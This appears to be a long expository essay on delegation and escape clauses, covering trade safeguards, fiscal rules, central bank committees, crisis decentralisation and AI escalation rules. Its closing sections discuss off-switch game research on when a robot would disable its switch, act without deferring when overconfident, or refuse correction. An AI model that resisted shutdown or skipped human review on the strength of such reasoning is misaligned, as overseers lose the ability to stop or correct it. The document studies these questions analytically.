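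Ahmadzadeh (2023), in *Costly state verification with ex post participation constraint*, also finds that the best non-random scheme inspects only intermediate cases. Such a scheme would reverse the usual logic of emergency powers, because the largest shocks would get a generous standard allowance without scrutiny while moderate claims would be investigated.

### Sticking to the rule after the check

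Checking only the middle requires the principal to keep promises it would rather break once it knows the state. When the state is 0.77, the agent wants an action of 0.87 and could take 0.9 without a check. The principal must therefore offer at least 0.84 to make the agent ask for verification, and must still grant it after learning that 0.77 would be right. The principal must also penalise an agent that asks for verification when the state is 0.6, although by then both would prefer the right action to the penalty.

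A headquarters that has just read a manager's documents may find it hard to impose a budget it knows is wrong. Halac and Yared therefore consider a principal who can revise the permitted actions after seeing whether the agent asked for verification and what the verification revealed. This principal always grants the right action after verification. They show that, if preferences meet a condition that the standard models satisfy, the cap with an escape clause is then the best rule whenever verification is worth its cost.

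The middle scheme falls apart because the principal can't credibly commit to it. If a check brings only the right action, agents at the top of the middle band will ask for one only if the high unverified option is unattractive. With a bias of 0.1, that option would have to be 0.2 above the state, which is 0.1 more than even the agent wants. But once an agent has declined a check, both sides would rather lower that option, and the principal can't credibly refuse to do so.

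So the escape clause requires less self-restraint from the principal than the alternative does, but it still requires some. In the running example, with a cap of 0.6 and a trigger of 0.8, the agent would like verification in every state above 0.6. If the principal can't penalise requests from states between 0.6 and 0.8, it verifies those too, and its loss rises to 0.024, more than it would lose with no escape clause.

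Halac and Yared note that a principal in this position may want requests to impose a loss on the agent. A loss of 0.2 would be enough in the example. In a state of 0.8, the agent would lose 0.36 by staying at the cap and the same amount by asking, 0.16 from the verified action plus 0.2 for the request. Agents in lower states would stay at the cap and those in higher states would ask, so the original rule survives without any penalties. This is Lohmann's mechanism with the roles exchanged, since the loss now falls on the agent that wants the exception. Heavy paperwork or a public hearing can therefore be useful even when it produces no information.

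### Tariffs as a test case

Trade agreements have this structure. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiate a maximum tariff for each product, called a tariff binding, and may charge less. A government that wants to exceed the binding temporarily generally has to investigate and show that imports have seriously injured a domestic industry or threaten to. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models the binding as a cap and the investigation as costly verification.

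In their model the shock is political pressure from domestic producers, which other countries can't observe. If a government gives those producers' profits a weight of 1 + θ and everyone else's welfare a weight of 1, the tariff that is best for the two trading countries together is θ/(2 − θ). With a θ of 0.2, that is about 11 per cent. The importing government is biased towards a higher tariff because its country's buying power lets it push down the price that foreign exporters receive. If foreign suppliers offer twice as much at any given price, relative to their country's size, a country with a quarter of world demand would choose a tariff of about 17 per cent, and one with half of world demand would choose about 22 per cent.

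The best trigger is the pressure at which the joint gain from a higher tariff just covers the cost of an investigation. The importing government would prefer a lower trigger, since it ignores the harm to foreign exporters. Beshkar and Bond see a parallel in the WTO's requirement that the injury be "serious".

The model predicts that countries with more buying power in a product should have lower tariff caps and make more use of safeguards, the WTO's main escape clause. In data from WTO members, average caps are lower and more sectors have used safeguards where the importing country has more influence over world prices. Standard models of trade bargaining predict no link between buying power and negotiated tariffs, so these findings are reasonable support for the idea that the caps reflect a need for flexibility.

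The model also predicts that cheaper verification leads to lower caps, as in the table above. Beshkar and Bond cite a finding that countries with antidumping laws, which provide procedures for such investigations, have lower caps. This evidence is weaker, because a government that favours open trade might accept low caps anyway and pass an antidumping law to reassure its industries.

Governments have used discretion below the cap far more than the escape clause. Across 106 members, tariffs were below the cap for 54 per cent of product lines in 2007. Safeguard cases affected only 0.4 per cent of lines, and governments adopted measures in fewer than half of those. But the lines with room below the cap accounted for only 22 per cent of imports. Most trade was in products whose tariffs were already at the cap, where an escape clause matters most.

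### When the agent can simply break the rule

An importing country or a division manager may have to ask before exceeding a limit, but a national government often doesn't. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that can borrow whatever it likes and faces only a penalty afterwards. The government knows how urgent spending is, but it gives too much weight to the present, and nobody verifies its claims.

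The penalties hurt society as well as the government, and they can only be so severe. They include European Union sanctions, higher interest rates on government debt and the bad example that a breach sets for later governments. When no outside body enforces a rule, Halac and Yared find that the punishment is a period of overspending.

The best rule uses either no penalty or the largest one available. A medium-sized penalty could also influence the government, but it would harm society more often and discipline the government less. Under a condition that many common distributions of shocks satisfy, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach.

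Society then has to decide how strict the limit should be. If the limit is loose enough, the government will obey it after every shock and never face the penalty. A stricter limit restrains borrowing in ordinary years, but after a large enough shock the government will break it and accept the penalty. Suppose society gains 1 unit from the stricter limit in each ordinary year and loses 10 units in each extreme year. The stricter limit is then better as long as fewer than one year in eleven is extreme. In the full model, the best rule results in breaches only if the available penalties are weak and the shocks that cause breaches are relatively unlikely.

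A breach can therefore serve as an escape clause. The government shows that its need is great by accepting a penalty it would avoid in normal times. Halac and Yared suggest reading the rule as an escape clause with a penalty for using it, and cite the Swiss debt brake, a constitutional limit on federal spending, as an example.

This does not excuse most actual breaches. Halac and Yared cite International Monetary Fund figures showing that governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. Breaches are more frequent after bad shocks, as the model predicts, but rare shocks can't explain breaches this common. A limit broken that often is probably too strict for the penalties behind it. In the model, the best limit is looser when penalties are weaker or when large spending needs are more likely.

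### Not knowing how often extremes occur

The principal has to know how likely the various states are to find the best cap, but not to decide how far above the cap to set the trigger. In the running example, that distance is 0.2 because verification costs 0.04, however often extreme states occur.

Verification also gives the principal some protection if it has misjudged how common emergencies are. With a cap of 0.6 and a trigger of 0.8, the loss is at most 0.04 in every state. With the best simple cap, 0.75, the loss reaches 0.0625 in states of 0.5 and 1.

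Without verification, a principal who knows nothing about the odds can use the random rules of He and colleagues. With a constant bias of 0.5, their lottery between two rules reduces the worst expected loss, which they call regret, from 1/4 to 3/16. Their best rule reduces it to about 0.167. Under that rule, the default action is about 0.41, and actions between that and about 0.59 are forbidden. The principal randomly draws both ends of the range of discretion above this gap.

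The principal can run this as an application process. It first announces the lowest action in the higher range. The agent then either keeps the default or applies to leave it, and a lottery decides whether the application succeeds. Nobody examines the agent's evidence, because the gap is enough to keep agents in low states at the default.

The same rule remains best if the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias. If the bias grows with the state and is small in the lowest states, as in the running example, the gap disappears and the principal draws a cap at random.

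The benefit depends heavily on the size of the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the best random rule improves on complete freedom by about 0.01 per cent. These rules are therefore no substitute for verification when the agent is only slightly biased.

### Checks that are wrong or late

Halac and Yared assume that verification reveals the state perfectly and before the agent acts. Neither is likely in a crisis. Documents may be incomplete, and Beshkar and Bond describe trade investigations as usually very costly and slow.

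If one check in four reveals nothing, the expected loss in the running example rises only from 0.0187 to 0.0188. After an inconclusive check, the principal still knows that the agent asked. If the penalty for an unjustified request is large enough, only agents in states above 0.8 have a reason to ask, so the principal can allow an action of 0.9, the average of those states. An action of 0.5 is a large enough penalty when a successful check shows that the request was unjustified.

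False results are much more damaging. Suppose every check gives an answer, but one in ten genuine emergencies wrongly appears to be below the trigger. If the principal imposes the same penalty, the loss rises to 0.0219, and the principal would have been better off with the simple cap. The principal could soften the penalty, but that would deter fewer unjustified requests. Halac and Yared expect their main results to survive if verification is accurate enough. If it is very inaccurate, it becomes just another cost.

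Being able to commit to a promise can also be more valuable to a principal when evidence is fallible. In some earlier models of evidence, where the agent wants the same thing whatever it knows, the principal gains nothing from being able to commit. Silva (2020) shows in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* that this result depends on the evidence being perfectly accurate.

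Delay is the more serious objection. Suppose the agent has to stay at the cap until the check is complete, and the check takes a fifth of the shock's duration. Even with the cap and trigger adjusted for the delay, the loss in the example is 0.0205, so the delay removes about 85 per cent of the escape clause's benefit. If the check takes more than about 36 per cent of the shock's duration, the clause provides no benefit.

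Halac and Yared mention that extreme states may be easier to verify because they are more visible, and that visibility could also speed up the check. The principal can also reduce the problem of delay by letting the agent act first and checking afterwards, much as a Treasury order to the Bank of England takes effect before Parliament votes on it. If the agent expects a large enough penalty for a false claim, it will exceed the cap only when the state justifies it, and the delay does no harm.

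Checking afterwards also lets the principal save money by examining only some claims, chosen at random. In theory, very rare checks with enormous penalties would achieve nearly perfect results at almost no cost. Halac and Yared regard this as implausible, since real penalties have limits and outsiders can't easily confirm that the principal chose the claims at random. A later check also requires someone who can still be punished and a decision that can still be corrected. A government that has lost an election has little to fear from an audit of its emergency spending, and the audit won't recover the money already spent.

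## Leaving the agent in charge when the shock is large

Overrides and escape clauses both require the principal to decide, or at least check, something during the shock. The principal may have good reason to use neither. In the basic delegation model, the agent's knowledge is worth more when the right action is harder to predict, and in a crisis the principal has little time to acquire that knowledge. An agent also has less reason to prepare for an emergency if they expect to lose the decision when it comes.

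The basic model ruled out payments between the two sides, but *Sharing revenue and control* (Hagiu and Wright, 2016) allows them and reaches a similar result. In its model, a company such as a hotel chain shares revenue with its franchisees, and a franchisee with a smaller share departs further from what the chain wants. When the franchisees' private information varies more, the chain should leave more decisions to them, at least if that information is spread evenly over its range and some milder assumptions hold.

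### Real authority when time is short

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows nothing about the options will usually approve whatever the agent recommends, because their own choice might be far worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

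In their model, the principal learns what each option would bring with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The principal's favourite option earns it B, and the agent's favourite earns the principal αB on average, where α is at most 1. Before counting the cost of its own effort, the principal expects

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

An informed principal picks its own favourite project, which is worth B to it. If only the agent is informed, the agent's favourite goes ahead, and if neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent's effort therefore matters most when the principal is uninformed, so the agent works less as E, the principal's chance of being informed, rises. Suppose the agent's chance of being informed, e, is 1 − E, and the principal expects αB from the agent's favourite, with α = 0.8. A principal who is informed half the time then expects 0.7B, while one who is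 informed a fifth of the time expects 0.712B. The less attentive principal does slightly better, even before counting the time it saves.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should take on more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. A promise to spend the time on leisure instead would not be believable. A crisis that puts dozens of decisions before headquarters at once presumably has the same effect as overload, without anyone planning it.

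Urgency also moves real authority to the agent. Suppose the agent's proposal is worth half as much on average as the principal's favourite, each day of investigation gives the principal a 10 per cent chance of finding that favourite, and nothing earns a return until someone acts. Another day's delay loses half of one day's full return, but gives a 10 per cent chance of gaining the other half on every remaining day, so it is worthwhile only while more than ten days remain. A principal with thirty days will investigate for up to twenty, and one with ten or fewer will approve the proposal at once. Higher stakes don't change this, because they increase the loss and the gain from delay equally. A worse proposal does make investigation worthwhile closer to the deadline. If it were worth only a fifth as much as the principal's favourite, the principal would investigate whenever more than two and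 a half days remained.

None of this shows that the principal should give up the right to override. A right that the principal is too slow or too busy to use does little harm unless the agent gathers less information because it might be overruled. Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course, in which a superior with many agents builds a reputation for overruling them only when their choices would cause the superior a loss. This preserves much of the agents' initiative and keeps the override for important matters, which is roughly what supporters of emergency powers want.

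### The agent's work before the crisis

*Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope* (Roider, 2009) makes a stronger argument for giving up the override. In its model, an agent who dislikes risk first decides how large to make a project, and whoever has control then decides how boldly to run it. Bolder choices bring higher average returns and more risk. The principal does not mind risk, so a principal who keeps control will always choose the boldest course. The agent foresees this and keeps the project small.

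With one set of values for Roider's model, the agent builds a project of size 0.2 if the principal keeps control, and the expected return is 0.2. If the agent has control, it builds a project of size 0.35 and runs it at 71 per cent of full boldness, which raises the expected return to 0.25 and leaves both sides better off. But once the project exists, the principal could raise the expected return to 0.35 by seizing control and running the project at full boldness. An agent who thought this likely would have built the smaller project. The principal therefore gains from delegation only if it can't take the decision back.

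Delegation matters in this model only when risk is above a threshold and rises steeply with boldness. Roider also considers a standing level of risk that the agent knows about before starting work. His argument therefore applies to an agent who always works in a dangerous environment, and much less to one hit by a shock nobody had considered, because fear of losing control in such a shock can't have influenced the agent's earlier effort.

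Roider illustrates the argument about initiative with the fur trade around Hudson Bay. The Hudson's Bay Company made its decisions in London, and ships could bring new instructions only once a year. Its rival, the North West Company, let its traders inland decide for themselves. Although the North West Company's transport costs were twice as high, it had 80 per cent of the market by 1809. The Hudson's Bay Company then copied its rival's organisation and had absorbed the rival by about 1820. The case fits the argument, but Roider acknowledges that the North West Company probably also made better use of local knowledge.

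### A committee that responds without an override

The problem is different in central banking, because everyone can see the shock and the worry is that a strict banker will ignore it. In Lohmann's model, the government deals with this by threatening to override the banker. Mihov and Sibert instead propose a committee whose members have their own reasons to respond to large shocks and hold back after small ones.

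Their committee has two members, who serve overlapping terms of two periods each. "Hawks" always vote for zero inflation. "Doves" want whatever is best for society, which includes using unexpected inflation to raise output. Nobody can tell from outside which kind a member is. In this model the shock, s, determines how much output a given amount of unexpected inflation produces. With the weight on output set to 1, society's loss is

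½ × inflation² − s × (inflation − expected inflation)

A dove with no thought for the future would choose inflation equal to s. Each period then runs as follows:

1. People form their expectations of inflation, and everyone observes the shock.
2. The two members vote, and the bank publishes their votes. If they disagree, inflation is about 29 per cent of what the dove wanted.
3. A dove in its second period votes for inflation, because it has no further use for a reputation.
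4. A dove in its first period can vote for zero inflation and pass for a hawk. People will then expect less inflation in the next period, which makes the dove's later surprise less costly.

A new dove that holds back loses s²/4, because inflation will be further from the level it considers best. This loss quadruples when the shock doubles, but the value of a reputation has an upper limit, however large the shock. So new doves all imitate hawks after small shocks and all vote for inflation after large ones. After medium-sized shocks, they choose at random, and are more likely to vote for inflation when the shock is larger.

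Suppose that 30 per cent of potential members are hawks, that doves value the next period at 80 per cent of the present one, and that shocks follow a lognormal distribution with a mean and variance of 1. In the model, new doves then hold back after shocks below about 0.69, which make up roughly half of all shocks, and always vote for inflation after shocks above about 1.26, which make up roughly a quarter. On average, the committee sets inflation at about 21 per cent of a lone dove's choice after a small shock and 61 per cent after a large one.

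In Mihov and Sibert's calculations with this variance, the committee does better than either a zero-inflation rule or a lone dove, whatever the proportion of hawks. The committee needs at least about 35 per cent hawks to beat the rule if the variance is 0.5, and at least about 40 per cent doves to beat the lone dove if it is 1.5. Both figures assume that doves care a good deal about the next period. A government can roughly influence these proportions without knowing any candidate's views precisely, for example by appointing more people from finance or from manufacturing.

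The scheme's weakness is that its response depends on who happens to be on the committee. With 30 per cent hawks, both members will be hawks 9 per cent of the time. The committee will then do nothing about any shock, however large, and the government has no recourse. Ian Macfarlane wanted to keep Australia's override for this kind of deadlock. Larger committees would be less likely to consist entirely of hawks, but a single dove's vote would also count for less.

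### Firms in the Great Recession

During the 1920–21 recession, managers at the chemical company DuPont disagreed about who should be in charge. One wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full power to meet the crisis. Another wanted to give the heads of the product divisions full authority over their own businesses, and the company did so in September 1921. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) tell this story in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, then test both views against the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

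The researchers used two samples. The first covers medium-sized manufacturing firms in ten OECD countries, whose plant managers gave telephone interviews, mostly in 2006. Sales figures were available for 1,330 of the firms. The second covers about 8,800 American plants from a Census Bureau survey, which asked managers in 2010 about conditions both then and in 2005. Both surveys asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. The researchers combined the answers into a single score for decentralisation.

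To measure how hard the crisis hit, Aghion and colleagues compared exports in 2008–09 with exports in 2006–07 for each industry in each country. For the American plants, they used exports of the products each plant made. As an alternative measure, they used the durability of an industry's goods, since customers can postpone buying a machine more easily than food.

Where exports fell, sales at the more decentralised firms shrank by 8.2 per cent a year, against 11.8 per cent at the more centralised ones. Where exports did not fall, there was almost no difference. The gap among the American plants was similar, at 3.5 percentage points. Decentralised firms and plants in the worst-hit industries also did better on productivity. The advantage came mainly from managers' freedom over marketing and new products. It was larger in industries where plants were adding and dropping more products, which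 supports the explanation that local knowledge had become more valuable.

Firms weren't centralised or decentralised at random, so some unmeasured difference could explain part of the result. But Aghion and colleagues found no advantage for decentralised firms before the crisis, and the American result held when they compared plants within the same firm, which makes the finding fairly convincing. It concerns firms that had given their plant managers power before the crisis, so it doesn't show what happens when headquarters takes power back partway through. Headquarters could presumably still overrule the plant manager in all of these firms. The American sample also required sales figures from both 2006 and 2009, so it leaves out plants that closed in between. The advantage was temporary, and by 2012 centralised American plants in the worst-hit industries were recovering faster.

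### Where decisions go under threat

High-reliability organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). They described a strict hierarchy in which authority still shifts to the people with the relevant expertise during intense flight operations. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flights without first asking a superior.

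Small groups can do something similar without years of practice. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a third member without power. Members were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent.

Organisations under threat often centralise control instead of leaving the agent in charge. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed evidence on individuals, groups and organisations, and argued that threats make all of them take in less information and concentrate control. If both happen together, decisions move up to people who are learning less about the situation. But Aghion and colleagues found that firms facing larger negative shocks were more likely to decentralise afterwards, although the study had repeat data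 for only some firms. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the effect Staw and colleagues described, calls for more work on which kinds of threat produce it and under what conditions. The tendency to centralise under threat doesn't show that centralising works, and it gives a principal reason to distrust its own urge to take over.

### Machines that act before people can

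Some aviation emergencies last only seconds. On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller, who did not know this, told them to descend. They followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their TCAS instruction and also descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on board.

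Either source of instructions might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, but the human override reached only one of them, which created the danger. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. On some Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself. However, the system doesn't give instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground, so it gave none before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

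The US Air Force's F-16 fighters began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The computer continually works out the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If that path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control. It acts without approval because a pilot who has blacked out in a tight turn can't give it, but a conscious pilot can override it. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. That is strong evidence for letting the computer act without approval in this one situation, where the right action is nearly always the same and waiting is fatal.

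### When the case holds

Aghion and colleagues' model of a firm shows what the case for leaving the agent in charge depends on. Headquarters gains from keeping control by

P × (1 − α) × k − C

Here P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results that the manager has chosen badly, and 1 − α is the chance that the two sides prefer different actions. The profit lost when they disagree and the manager prevails is k, and C is the cost of monitoring. A crisis lowers P by making results harder to interpret. It may also raise k by worsening the conflict, for example when a manager resists laying off staff. If P halves, k must more than double for central control to become more attractive.

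*Never Waste a Good Crisis?* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the study, assumed that bad times bring managers' interests closer to the firm's, which would lower k. The later version assumes that k rises. It also tests whether fear of bankruptcy had improved managers' behaviour, and finds that allowing for bankruptcy risk barely changes the result. Decentralised firms did better on balance, but the data don't measure how far managers' interests had moved.

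The principal should leave the agent in charge during a large shock only if the agent's bias and error have not grown faster than its informational advantage. An F-16's computer has no interests of its own, and its calculations don't become less accurate as the ground approaches, though an error in its map would make it fail. A plant manager is in a much worse position to decide whether to close the plant, because few people have a stronger interest in the answer, even though nobody knows more about the plant.

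## Letting an autonomous system decide when to hand over

During a large shock, the agent may be the first to notice that its judgement is no longer good enough, because it examines every case while the principal sees very few. The principal can therefore let the agent make most decisions and have it hand back the ones it might get wrong. This is called referral, or escalation in work on AI agents.

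A system that refers only some cases to people saves their attention. Suppose a system handles 1,000 insurance claims. On average, it decides correctly on 99.5 per cent of the 900 routine claims and 80 per cent of the 100 unusual ones. A review costs 1 unit, an error costs 50, and reviewers make no mistakes. If the system decides everything, its errors cost 1,225 units on average. If people review everything, the reviews cost 1,000. If the system refers only the unusual claims, the average total falls to 325.

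An agent that refers a decision asks to be relieved of it, and asking too rarely is more dangerous than asking too often. Under an escape clause, by contrast, the principal has to deter unjustified requests.

### The rule for a single case

Let p be the system's chance of being right, c the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong action. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × w on average, and referral costs c. The system should act alone only when

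p ≥ 1 − c/w

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the system needs to be at least 98 per cent sure that it is right before it acts alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided that the system accurately estimates its chance of being right. A system that overestimates this chance by three percentage points would act alone when the true figure was only 95 per cent. The expected cost of acting alone would then be two and a half times the cost of a review.

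C. K. Chow developed the rule long before AI agents existed, for machines that recognise printed characters, and described the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. His machine could decline to classify a character, which researchers call the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a rejection costs 0.2 times as much as an error, the machine only needs to determine whether its chance of being right is above 0.8, not its exact value.

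Chow assumed that the relevant probabilities were known, but real systems have to estimate them. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), describes the rule as inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. Designers can instead choose the threshold by testing different values. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation, with a second model that estimates whether a language model's decision is right. It uses the threshold that works best on cases kept out of training, with reviewers' time valued at their hourly rate.

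Language models find it easier to follow the rule than to estimate their own accuracy. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one to write out the comparison of costs, it made almost no mistakes when told how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information it chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and most of the models they tested overestimated their own accuracy.

### Higher stakes and busier reviewers

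| Cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of a review | Chance of being right needed to act alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The confidence a system needs to act alone rises with the stakes, so it has to estimate the possible harm as well as its own accuracy. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, in which a system should reject a case, or decline to decide it, when the expected loss is at least as large as the cost of rejecting. Suppose a review costs £5 and a system is 99 per cent sure that a payment is correct. If the payment is £100, the expected loss is £1 and the system should pay. If it is £10,000, the expected loss is £100 and the system should ask for a review, even though it is just as confident.

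Stakes matter here, unlike in the basic delegation model, because a review costs the same whatever the size of the payment.

A shock may also make it more harmful to hand a case to a human, because reviewers have more cases to handle and each delay does more damage. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of rejection, which is the penalty for handing over a case, differ from case to case, and the threshold for handing over moves with it. If a crisis makes errors and reviews both ten times as harmful, the two changes cancel out, and the system goes on deciding the same cases alone. A principal who wants more human attention in a crisis therefore has to keep spare reviewers in ordinary times.

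### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Chow's rule treats a rejected case as having a fixed cost, whoever handles it next. Research on "learning to defer" adds the possibility that the person who receives the case will get it wrong. If that person errs with probability h, and their errors cost as much as the system's, referral costs c + h × w. The system should then act alone when

p ≥ 1 − h − c/w

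Suppose an error is 50 times as bad as having to do a review. If the reviewer is never wrong, the system should hand over whenever its confidence is below 98 per cent. That threshold falls to 93 per cent if the reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and it never rises above the reviewer's own accuracy of 95 per cent, however high the stakes become.

A reviewer is also more likely to make mistakes on some cases than on others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses samples of an expert's past decisions to train two functions, one that makes predictions and one that decides whether the machine or that expert should handle a case. The system can then keep a case that is difficult for it if the expert would probably do worse.

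*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the comparison to several people. Suppose again that errors cost 50 times as much as an ordinary review. A generalist costs 1 and errs 10 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 6. A specialist costs 3 and errs 2 per cent of the time, for an expected cost of 4. The system should keep the cases it has at least a 92 per cent chance of getting right and send the rest to the specialist.

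The reviewer's goals may also differ from the principal's. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest. Xu supposes that the worker has information the algorithm lacks, but investigates too rarely because investigations take effort.

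Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the risk is above 30 per cent, the worker investigates only above 50 per cent, and the algorithm estimates the risk at 40 per cent. If the worker's own knowledge would move the estimate to either 20 or 60 per cent, the county would agree with the worker's decision in both cases, and referral helps. If it would move the estimate only to 35 or 45 per cent, the worker would never investigate, although the county would always want an investigation. Xu proves that referral benefits the principal only when the reviewer's information can change the decision and the principal would approve of the result either way. Requiring a person to decide every case can therefore make decisions worse.

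### The off-switch game

Referral is useful only if the system accepts the answer. A machine designed to complete a task has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, since it can't complete the task once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions in which a robot would do better, by its own goals, to let a person stop it. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human values. It has an action in mind and can do one of three things:

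- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene
- switch itself off, which is worth zero
- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the robot off

Suppose the human is rational, meaning that they allow every action that is good for them and stop every action that is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the human's decision is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot can learn which it is from the human's choice, and a robot whose goal is the human's benefit loses nothing when the human stops a harmful action. If the switch were instead tripped at random by lightning, the robot would learn nothing about the action, and a robot that expected its action to do good would be better off disabling the switch.

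For example, suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect human yields 9, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, deferring yields

9 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9 − 14e

Deferring yields more than the 4 from acting as long as the human's error rate, e, is below about 36 per cent, so the robot can gain by deferring even to a quite unreliable human. But if the robot puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.999, acting yields 9.94 and deferring yields 9.99 − 10.04e. The robot then defers only if the human errs less than about 0.5 per cent of the time.

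| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best result without the human | Result with a perfect human | Human error rate below which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 0.999 | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

Overconfidence removes a robot's incentive to defer to a human. Suppose the robot's planned action has a 0.9 probability of being good, but the robot believes the probability is 0.999, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts immediately and gets an average payoff of 4, when deferring would have brought 8.3.

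Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot's gain from waiting is

σ² × r − |μ| × q

Here r measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's true value, and q is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. If the robot has no uncertainty, σ² is zero, so it can only lose by waiting for a human who might overrule it.

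Sometimes an autonomous system should keep control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and consider it irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Designers also should not make a robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' calculations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and a robot with too little confidence is ineffective.

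### Different kinds of human error

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumptions about normal distributions and particular patterns of error. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case.

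Whether the robot should defer depends on which kind of error the human tends to make. In the example, if the human stops good actions at rate x and allows bad ones at rate y, deferring yields 9 × (1 − x) − 5y. A human who allows everything has an x of 0 and a y of 1, so deferring yields 4, the same as acting alone. Such a supervisor is useless but gives the robot no reason to avoid supervision. A nervous supervisor who catches every bad action but also stops 60 per cent of good ones reduces the yield to 3.6, so the robot does better to act alone. In a crisis, when people may be inclined to stop everything, a robot of this kind could have less reason to defer than on an ordinary day.

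Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who sometimes picks the worst option on purpose. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this artificial in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their version, the human first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, including some mistaken choices, and the robot uses them to estimate what the human wants. Like the original analysis, they conclude that when the human can make mistakes, the robot defers only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty alone is not always enough. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the robot also faces other agents.

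Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 such choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Robots that also kept track of how wrong the estimate might be deferred in some of the simulations, even when they calculated their uncertainty only roughly. This matters because an ordinary neural network gives a single estimate unless its designers add some measure of uncertainty.

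They also show that if a robot is certain about its decision, it won't defer even to a perfect human when asking has any drawback. In the example with a probability of 0.999, a perfect human improves the result by only 0.05, so asking isn't worthwhile if its drawbacks outweigh that gain. A burdensome procedure can improve an escape clause, but here it would discourage the system from asking when it should.

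### When certainty replaces deference

In all of these results, deference depends on doubt, and a system that learns will have less doubt over time. Suppose the robot in the example begins with a probability of 0.9 that an action is good and asks a human who errs 10 per cent of the time. If the human allows the action, the robot's probability rises to about 0.988. It would now defer only to someone who errs less than 6 per cent of the time, so it stops asking about actions of that kind after one approval.

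A robot that is confident an action is harmless may take it without asking the human. If the robot is right, this does little harm and saves the human's time. But a shock can change an action's effects without changing the robot's belief about them. A trading program might learn from years of approvals that a certain sale is harmless, and be just as sure of it on a day when every other firm is selling too.

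More evidence doesn't help a robot if the possible human goals it considers leave out the true ones. Carey makes this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL is a general method for robots that learn human goals by working with people, and such a robot can refuse correction if its model of those goals is wrong. To avoid this, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which would make the calculations unmanageable.

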